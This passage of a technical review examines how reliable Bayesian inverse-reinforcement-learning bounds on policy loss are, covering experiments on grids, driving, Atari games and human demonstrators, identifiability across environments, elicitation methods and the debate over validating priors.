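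A test of this kind can also expose a wrong model of the demonstrator, as Brown and Niekum found when they set c too high for demonstrators who made mistakes. Brown and colleagues tested a more extreme mismatch, but measured the learned policy's loss and not a bound. They used 100 smaller grids and again drew the true weights uniformly. The demonstrator moved at random, while the Bayesian method's likelihood assumed a nearly optimal one. The average loss was 3.5 after two demonstrations and 3.2 after thirty. With optimal demonstrations, it fell from 0.044 to 0.006.

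The coverage argument also requires that the choice of policy depend on the true reward only through the demonstrations. A policy learned from the demonstrations meets this condition. But when Brown and Niekum varied the quality of the evaluated policy, they used the true reward to make it worse, so their choice of policy depended on information that the posterior does not contain. This may explain why coverage fell for the worst policies after one demonstration, even though the prior was correct.

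### Ranking three ways of driving

Brown and Niekum used hand-written reward functions to produce a demonstration and three driving policies, then judged the bounds only by how they ranked the policies. The 0.95-VaR bound ranked them correctly, which is evidence that the method can use a demonstration to discount unlikely rewards. The experiment did not test coverage, because they did not compare any bound with a true loss.

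They also gave the method the feature that mattered most, an indicator for collisions. The published bounds are averages, and the bounds for the safe policy and the policy that ignored other cars are close. These averages don't show how often a single demonstration would rank the policies correctly, but an analyst would normally have only one set of demonstrations.

### Deciding when to stop

Trinh and colleagues first tested their normalized bound, in which 1 means no better than random, on 25-cell grids with four features. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair. The bound was at least as large as the true normalized loss in almost all grids, and it fell close to zero within five or six demonstrations.

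They then tested whether a robot could use the bound to decide when it had seen enough demonstrations. They generated random versions of four environments: a grid, a driving task, a simulated moon landing and a task of moving towards a goal while avoiding lava. A simulated demonstrator acted optimally from randomly chosen states, and the robot knew which features the demonstrator's reward used. If the true reward weights came from a uniform distribution like the robot's prior, good coverage was again to be expected.

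The robot stopped when the 0.95-VaR of the normalized loss fell below a threshold between 0.1 and 0.5. The main measure of success was the F1 score:

F1 = TP / (TP + (FP + FN)/2)

TP is the number of times the robot stopped when its true loss was below the threshold. FP is the number of times it stopped too early, and FN is the number of times it kept asking although its loss was already low enough. In the grid and driving tasks, the score was close to its maximum of 1 at every threshold.

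A high F1 score doesn't imply good coverage. If the threshold is 0.3, a robot that computes a bound of 0.1 when its true loss is 0.25 makes the right decision, even though the bound is too low. Trinh and colleagues report coverage separately, and it was also high when the robot stopped.

They compared their VaR method with two simpler stopping rules. One stopped when the learned policy had not changed for several demonstrations, and its F1 scores were significantly lower than the VaR method's. The other held out some demonstrations and stopped when the policy matched all of them. Its F1 scores didn't differ significantly from the VaR method's, but it required more demonstrations. They also computed the older theoretical bounds on a set of grids, and these would have required at least 180,451 demonstrations to reach a threshold of 0.3.

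Mistakes by the demonstrator mainly caused the robot to stop too early. The false positive rate stayed below 5 percent until about 20 percent of the demonstrations were suboptimal. In another test, the robot correctly asked for more demonstrations when those it had were redundant or ambiguous.

When the bound is recomputed with MCMC after every demonstration, sampling error can push it below the stopping threshold at each calculation. The 95 percent confidence level for sampling error applies to one calculation, so the chance of at least one such error over a long series is higher than 5 percent. If the calculation is exact and the prior and likelihood are right, stopping at a low bound does not reduce average coverage, because the posterior is correct for whatever demonstrations the robot has at that point.

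### Eleven people with known rewards

Trinh and colleagues also recruited 11 participants to teach a simulated agent through an online interface. In the grid task, they gave each participant a random set of feature weights to follow. In the driving task, participants chose their own weights for five features: the three lanes, collisions and a patch of dirt. For example, a participant who preferred the right-hand lane and wanted to avoid accidents could weight the lanes 1, 2 and 3, and collisions −10.

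Participants gave demonstrations one at a time until the agent signaled that it had enough. They then watched the learned policy and, without knowing which stopping rule the agent used, rated from 1 to 5 how well the policy matched their intent. The VaR rule used a threshold of 0.3.

| Measure | VaR bound | Stop when the policy settles | Stop when it matches held-out demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
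| Share of states demonstrated, grid | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Share of states demonstrated, driving | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Average rating, grid | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Average rating, driving | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant in both tasks, but the differences in ratings were not. The evidence that the VaR rule needs fewer demonstrations is therefore stronger than the evidence that people prefer the policies it produces.

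The study reports participants' ratings but did not measure coverage, although the researchers had each participant's weights and could have computed the true loss and compared it with the bound. A person watching a policy may not notice a rare but serious mistake. The participants had also just taught the agent when they rated it, so a policy that reproduced their demonstrations could look right to them even if it would perform badly elsewhere.

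The study usefully took its driving rewards from people, whereas the simulations drew theirs at random. But participants could only weight the features they were given, so the agent's feature list was correct by construction. In the driving task, 8 percent of their demonstrations were suboptimal under their own weights. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that people follow even their own reward function imperfectly. Some participants may instead have cared about something the five features left out, such as the distance to the car ahead, or chosen weights that didn't express what they wanted. Asking participants to explain their choices would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

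### Atari games with a hidden score

Brown and colleagues tested Bayesian REX on Atari games, where the true reward was the game's score rather than one chosen to suit the method. They removed the score from the images and gave the method 12 demonstrations ranked correctly by score. A neural network had learned the features from those demonstrations, so nobody knew whether a weighted sum of those features could reproduce the score.

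These tests can't measure coverage, because Bayesian REX computes returns in the units of its learned reward, whose weights are scaled so that their squares sum to 1. A lower bound of 31.5 in those units can't be compared with a game score of 2,587. Brown and colleagues instead checked whether policies with higher game scores also had higher bounds. They tested four versions of a policy, saved at different stages of training on the true score, and a policy that did nothing.

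| Game | Bounds for the four trained policies | Bound for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Same order as the scores | Lowest, as it should be |
| Enduro | Same order as the scores | Lowest, as it should be |
| Space Invaders | A good guide to the scores | Low, as it should be |
| Breakout | Same order as the scores | Higher than for the weakest trained policy |
| Seaquest | Better two separated from worse two | Very high, despite a score of zero |

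The low bound for the highest-scoring policy in Breakout, described earlier, would lead an operator to reject a good policy. The error in Seaquest is more dangerous because it could lead the operator to accept a policy that never scores. Adding one ranked demonstration, in which the player did nothing for 3,000 steps, corrected the Seaquest error.

Game length may explain part of the success with the trained policies. In Beam Rider, the better policies also survived longer, from about 1,370 steps for the worst to 2,970 for the best, so a small reward for every step would rank them correctly. The prior used by Brown and colleagues may have encouraged such rewards, because it excluded every reward under which the lowest-ranked demonstration had a negative return, and rewarding survival is one way to satisfy that condition.

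A test with human players rules out game length as the explanation, because all four Beam Rider demonstrations lasted 1,000 steps. One player tried to do well, one played badly, one moved and fired but avoided hitting enemies, and one sought out enemy bullets. Their scores were 1,092, 396, 176 and 0, and the lower bounds followed the same order at 5.8, 4.5, 2.4 and 0.8. A similar test in the racing game Enduro also gave the highest bound to good driving and the lowest to ramming other cars. The learned features therefore captured more than game length in these two games, though four demonstrations in each are a small sample.

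### A more demanding test

None of these four papers reports how often a bound on policy loss held after the researchers deliberately used a wrong reward prior or withheld a feature that affected the true reward. Bobu and colleagues withheld features in their robot arm experiments but didn't compute performance bounds.

Intervals with good average coverage over the prior can also have poor coverage for the rewards that matter most. In Bajgar and colleagues' grids, the prior for each cell's reward has mean −1 and standard deviation 3. If the demonstrations provide no information about a cell's reward, its 90 percent interval runs from −5.9 to 3.9. This interval contains 90 percent of rewards drawn from the prior but excludes a hazard's reward of −7.

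The uniform prior on Brown and Niekum's grids also makes some important rewards rare. With eight features, the probability that one carries more than half of the total absolute weight is 8 × 0.5⁷, or about 6 percent, and the probability that one carries more than nine tenths is less than one in a million. A hospital robot's true reward might well have this form, with the penalty for dropping a patient outweighing everything else. About 12 of the 200 random grids would have had a feature with more than half the weight. A coverage of 98 percent corresponds to four failures in 200, and if all four were among those 12 grids, coverage for such rewards would be only about two thirds.

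A more informative version of the grid test could use the same algorithm and demonstrations as follows.

1. Choose a range of true weight vectors, including some that the prior makes improbable, such as one with a single dominant hazard.
2. For each vector, generate several hundred grids with demonstrations.
3. Compute the bound with all eight features, then again with one feature withheld. Repeat this for a feature that the demonstrator often meets and for one that the demonstrator always avoids.
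4. Calculate the true loss using all eight features.
5. Report coverage and the size of any shortfall for each weight vector and each withheld feature, as well as the averages.

If true coverage were 95 percent, an estimate of it from 400 grids per weight vector would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. With 20 grids, the standard error would be about 5 points, too large to distinguish slightly low coverage from good coverage.

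Withholding a feature could matter a great deal on these grids. The method would assign zero reward to every cell with that feature, an average error of 0.125, and the omitted-feature inequality allows an extra loss of up to 2.5 for that error. The actual effect would probably be smaller, but only an experiment can show by how much.

The two-route example is simple enough for this kind of test to be worked out exactly. The analyst uses the uniform prior on 0 to 5, which gives a bound of 1.8. However, the true r may come from another distribution, and the red cell at the detour may carry a penalty that the features leave out. The table shows the coverage among demonstrators who prefer white.

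| True distribution of r | No hidden cost | Hidden cost of 1 | Hidden cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 98% | 94% | 83% |
| Uniform, 0 to 5 | 95% | 70% | 45% |
| Log-uniform, 0.1 to 10 | 68% | 58% | 45% |
| Uniform, 0 to 20 | 20% | 15% | 9% |

A test in which the true rewards are drawn from the prior and the features are complete would show only the 95 percent coverage in the second row. A single test under other conditions could also mislead. With exponential rewards and a hidden cost of 1, coverage is 94 percent even though the prior is wrong and a feature is missing, because the prior's tail is longer than necessary and almost makes up for the missing cost.

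Coverage is easier to interpret when it is reported separately for each reward. If the hidden cost is 1, the bound holds for r up to 3.8 and fails for any larger r. Someone who knows the floor can then ask whether a red cell might be worse than 3.8 white ones, without accepting anyone's distribution over r.

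## Collecting evidence that bears on the assumptions

An analyst can try to find out whether a red cell is worse than 3.8 white ones, since this is a fact about the demonstrator. They can watch the same person in another environment, watch other people, ask questions, or let the robot try its policy under supervision. They can use each kind of evidence to test something the original demonstrations left open, but each also requires its own assumption.

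| Evidence | What it can test | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in several environments | The size of penalties, including the prior's upper tail | The person has the same reward everywhere, and the features can express it |
| Demonstrations from many people | The prior, read as a claim about a population | The new person resembles the others |
| Comparisons, ratings and interviews | The size of penalties, and missing features | A model of how people answer |
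| Trial deployment | How often the policy fails | A definition of failure, and later conditions like those of the trials |

### The same person in another place

In the two-route example, the demonstrator preferred one white cell to one red cell, which shows only that r is above 1. Suppose the same demonstrator then faces a choice between crossing one red cell and crossing five white ones. An optimal demonstrator crosses the red cell if r is below 5 and takes the detour if it is above 5. The table gives the 0.95-VaR of the policy that crosses a red cell to avoid three white ones, before and after this second choice.

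| Prior on r | Bound before | Predicted chance of crossing red | Bound if the person crosses red | Bound if the person takes the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.0 | 98% | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Uniform, 0 to 5 | 1.8 | 100% | 1.8 | None, because the prior ruled this out |
| Log-uniform, 0.1 to 10 | 5.9 | 70% | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| Uniform, 0 to 20 | 16.1 | 21% | 1.8 | 16.3 |

If the person crosses red, the loss is below 2 under every prior, and the choice of prior hardly matters. If the person takes the detour, the bounds remain far apart, but the detour refutes one of the four priors. Observing the original choice a hundred times could not have produced either result. The new place splits the old feasible set, so observations can now revise part of the prior that they could not revise before.

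Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this method can achieve. They imagine an experimenter who can arrange any transitions between a fixed set of states. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the preference flips. The number of environments this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.

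No experiment of this kind can reveal the reward's overall scale or a constant added to every state. Neither unknown matters for a loss measured in a physical unit in a task that never ends. Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a grid of 100 cells. The highest reward was 10, and even the best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 in at least one cell.

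Detours of different lengths can also test the confidence parameter c, which one record of trips could not. A demonstrator who took the red route on 5 percent of trips could have had c = 0.5 and r = 6.89, c = 1 and r = 3.94, or c = 2 and r = 2.47. With a five-cell detour, the demonstrator would cross red on 28, 74 or 99 percent of trips, respectively. A few dozen trips would usually distinguish these pairs, provided the demonstrator is equally careful in both places.

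### When two environments are enough

For larger tasks, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition. They assume that the analyst knows each demonstrator's policy perfectly and that demonstrators earn a bonus for varying their actions, the model that Cao and colleagues also studied. One environment then leaves one free number for each state, its long-run value v(s). A second environment adds another set of values, but both sets have to produce the same reward for every action a in every state s:

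λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

The subscripts refer to the two environments. The analyst must also know λ, the size of the bonus. With |S| states, there are 2|S| unknown values. Rolland and colleagues prove that the demonstrations identify the reward, up to an added constant, if and only if the coefficient matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1.

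The coefficients depend only on the transition probabilities and discount factors, so an analyst can check the condition before collecting any demonstrations. For example, it held on a 100-cell grid where moves went astray at different rates in the two environments. Sometimes two demonstrators in the same environment are enough, if their discount factors differ.

In some tasks, demonstrations cannot identify the reward, however many environments they cover. This happens when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state. Demonstrations cannot show how much a person likes sunshine, because nothing the person does affects it. For the same reason, not knowing this is often harmless. In a simulation with random wind, Rolland and colleagues found that demonstrations from four agents facing different wind patterns were enough to plan correctly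 for new patterns, although the reward remained unidentified.

A short feature list makes identification easier. In a model of a firm's investments with 400 states, identification required a matrix of rank 799, but the matrix had rank 552. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three known features made it exactly identifiable from two environments. But the wrong three features would pass the rank test just as well, and the mistake would be detectable only if the demonstrations then failed to satisfy the equations.

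### A limited number of demonstrations

The rank condition assumes perfect knowledge of the policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that it can mislead badly without such knowledge. Its example has two states, with a true reward of 1 in one and 0 in the other. In the first environment, actions have no effect on where the agent goes next. In the second, one action in one state has a tiny effect. The rank condition holds, yet a reward with the opposite sign explains both demonstrators almost perfectly, because their actions had little or no influence on which state came next. In a third environment where actions do matter, an agent trained on the reversed reward loses about 4.8 under the true one.

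Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ. Each environment has a set of reward changes that cannot be detected from demonstrations in it, and θ measures how differently the two environments' sets are oriented. If the learned reward explains both demonstrators to within some error, the loss in any new environment is at most that error multiplied by a factor proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2). Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes this bound about 90 times larger. They acknowledge that the other constants in the factor are often large too, so the result is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for certifying a policy.

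Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environment for each new demonstration. The learner first goes through the available environments in turn to estimate the reward roughly. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the reward weights that remain most uncertain. With high probability, the resulting loss in any environment is at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments are available. The second comes from weights that none of the available environments reveals, such as the penalty for a blue cell that nobody can reach. More demonstrations don't reduce this term, and it grows with the square of the analyst's assumed limit on the size of the weights.

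In simulations with 100 random mazes, a learner that actively chose mazes needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. The learner often picked mazes whose goals were walled off, because the demonstrator's aimless wandering showed that the other cells were all equally attractive. These figures are for a version that skipped the initial cycle, even though the guarantee requires it. The version with the cycle caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

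The guarantee still requires a known class of rewards. Villin and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the analyst knows how reliably the demonstrator chooses. They extend the results, with an additional error, to demonstrators who depart from the model, but they do not extend them to cases where a feature is missing. Their tests used only simulated demonstrators whose rewards belonged to the assumed class.

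Choosing environments by a poor criterion can waste demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues describe an earlier method that collects demonstrations wherever the person's actions are hardest to predict. In their example, the method keeps returning to a cell the person cannot leave. All actions there are equally good, so the person's choices stay unpredictable and provide no information.

### Many people

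An analyst who has watched many people can replace a personal prior with an estimate of how rewards vary among them. The hierarchical model that pools related tasks can pool people in the same way. If θ stands for the unknown parameters of the population distribution and D₁, …, D_m for everyone's demonstrations, the prior for the next person is the average of the population distributions that remain plausible:

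P(R_new | D₁, …, D_m) = ∫ P(R_new | θ) · P(θ | D₁, …, D_m) dθ

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) tested a model of this kind on simulated demonstrators with different rewards. The model's policies had lower losses than policies from a model that assumed all demonstrators shared one reward, and the advantage grew with the number of demonstrations. As in the tests on random grids, the simulated rewards came from the same family of distributions that the model assumed.

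Suppose 200 people who preferred white in the original choice each then choose between one red cell and ten white ones. If 10 of them take the ten white cells, about 5 percent of this population has r above 10, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The 0.95 quantile of r is then about 10, and the bound for a new member of the population is about 7. This prior can be tested, because the analyst would have to abandon it if 40 of the next 200 people took the ten white cells.

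But the choices don't show how far above 10 those 5 percent are. If the amount by which their r exceeds 10 is exponentially distributed with a mean of 3, the 0.99-VaR is 11.8. If their r has a heavier tail, in which the share above x falls as (10/x)^1.3, the 0.99-VaR is 31.5. Both distributions predict the same choices at every detour of up to ten cells, so adding another thousand people would not help to distinguish them.

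The new person must also resemble the ones already observed. If the 200 were warehouse workers but the robot will work for nurses, and 30 percent of nurses have r above 10, the bound of 7 holds for only 70 percent of nurses. A nurse's own demonstrations can reveal an obvious mismatch, but they reveal little about the tail if the nurse has only chosen between one red and one white cell.

Records sometimes contain the rewards themselves. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) suggests taking them from doctors' notes, which often include the goal of a treatment. The method compares a new demonstrator's actions with those recorded under similar known rewards, so it needn't assume a softmax model. Someone still has to turn the written goal into a reward function correctly. The paper proves only that the posterior concentrates on the set of rewards equivalent to the true one, so the prior's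 weighting of rewards within that set remains.

### Asking people

Actions often don't show how strong a preference is, and simple comparisons have the same weakness. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example from training language models. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. A model that infers the strength of a preference from how often people express it would treat the two improvements as equally important. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that relies only on which of two responses is better can always find the model a developer would most prefer.

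Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better response. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, and participants estimated that stating an amount took 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 percent less squared error than one trained on choices. The amounts therefore contain consistent information that the choices lack, but the test compares stated amounts only with other stated amounts, and nobody paid. Whitfill and Slocum also assume that an extra dollar is worth the same however much a person has already spent, and they rescale each person's amounts to a common spread, which removes any real difference in how strongly people feel overall.

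In the two-route example, the analyst can ask how many white cells the demonstrator would cross to avoid a red one. Suppose the answer is four and the analyst starts with a flat prior on log r. If the logarithm of the answer has a standard deviation of 0.2, meaning that answers are typically off by about 20 percent, the 0.95-VaR is 2.6. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the bound rises to 6.1. The bound therefore depends on the assumed error as well as the answer. The analyst can check that error by asking several people and then watching whether they take detours of three, five and ten cells.

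The format of the question also affects how accurate the estimates are. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) finds that comparisons give more accurate estimates than ratings if people make few enough errors in comparing. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) suggests that people do not compare two things by first scoring each one. An error model fitted to ratings may therefore be wrong for comparisons, so an analyst who uses both formats needs to check the error model for each.

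Interviews are most useful for features that the demonstrations never varied. If the loud machine was off during every demonstration, the analyst can ask whether the person would mind the robot passing it while it is running. The person can also explain a choice that the model failed to predict. That explanation may be wrong, since people sometimes give plausible reasons that did not influence what they did. The analyst can test it by adding the suggested feature to the model and checking whether the model predicts the person's choices in a new setting.

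### Trying the policy out

A trial deployment tests the policy without using a reward prior or a feature list. Suppose the robot completes 300 independent lifts without a failure. If each lift fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300, which is 5 percent at p = 0.0099. The 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1 percent.

With no failures, 299 trials are enough to show a failure rate below 1 percent at this confidence level, but with one failure it takes 473. Even with a limit of 1 percent, a robot that does 20 lifts a day could drop a patient every five days on average. Showing that it drops fewer than one patient in 100,000 would require about 300,000 lifts without a drop, which is more than most trials can include.

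The trials must also be independent and similar to later use. If the 300 lifts involved only ten patients, and whether a lift fails depends entirely on the patient, they count as only ten trials and the upper limit is 26 percent. If all ten patients were lying flat, the trials don't measure the failure rate for patients who sit up.

A failure rate is also different from a policy loss. Even if the robot crosses the red cell 300 times without incident, the demonstrator might still have wanted it to take the detour every time. Trials measure how often something happens, but a person has to judge how bad it is. Suppose red cells are worse than white ones only because the robot may slip, and the demonstrator considers a slip as bad as 500 white cells. After 300 crossings without a slip, the chance of one is at most about 1 percent, so r is at most about 6 and the policy's loss is at most about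 3.

### Whether a prior needs validating

Often none of this evidence is available, and the bound then depends on a prior nobody has checked. Statisticians disagree about whether that is a defect.

For subjective Bayesians such as Bruno de Finetti, a probability is a person's degree of belief. These beliefs have to be coherent, which means that no set of bets the person considers fair should guarantee them a loss. The posterior follows from the prior and the likelihood, and the bound is a correct statement of what the analyst should believe after seeing the data. Bajgar and colleagues aim for a guarantee of this kind.

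In the two-route example, the analyst whose prior gives a bound of 1.8 and the one whose prior gives 16.1 can both be coherent. Checking coherence can still show that a prior misstates what someone believes. Under the uniform prior on 0 to 5, a demonstrator is certain to cross a red cell to avoid five white ones, so anyone who holds that prior should be willing to stake their savings on that choice. An analyst who refuses the bet isn't certain that r is at most 5, so the bound of 1.8 doesn't express their belief either. The robot's operator may have no reason to share either analyst's opinion.

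Critics reply that a safety claim should come with an error rate, meaning how often bounds produced this way are too low. The guarantee in Villin and colleagues' paper has this form, because it holds with high probability over the demonstrations for any true weights in the assumed class. But no useful bound can have such a guarantee when the evidence is a single choice by an optimal demonstrator. Everyone with r above 1 makes the same choice, so the analyst reports the same bound for all of them, and any finite bound is too low for someone. For example, a bound of 1.8 is always right for a person with r = 4 and always wrong for a person with r = 6.

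A different procedure can meet it. The analyst takes the demonstrator to the five-cell detour and reports a bound of 2 if the demonstrator crosses red, and no bound otherwise. This procedure needs no prior, and it is never wrong if demonstrators are optimal and the features are complete. The analyst could instead give an error rate for a population, such as the 200 people above, but the operator then has to accept the group's average risk as the risk for one person.

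Gelman and Shalizi take a third position, that the analyst should test the prior by its predictions and change it if it fails. The five-cell detour tests the four priors better than the original choice, which hardly tests them. If the demonstrator avoids red there, the uniform prior on 0 to 5 fails outright, and the exponential prior gave that choice a probability of only 2 percent. If the demonstrator crosses red, the result is not strong evidence against any of the priors, since even the uniform prior on 0 to 20 gave that choice a 21 percent chance.

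Testing 50 people who preferred white in the original choice makes the check much more severe. Under the exponential prior, about 49 of them should cross red at the five-cell detour, compared with about 35 under the log-uniform prior and about 11 under the uniform prior on 0 to 20. But this tests the priors as descriptions of those 50 people, and a subjective Bayesian with an opinion about one particular demonstrator doesn't claim to describe a group. It also tests only how much probability each prior puts below 5, so two priors that agree on that probability pass or fail together, even if they allow very different losses above 5.
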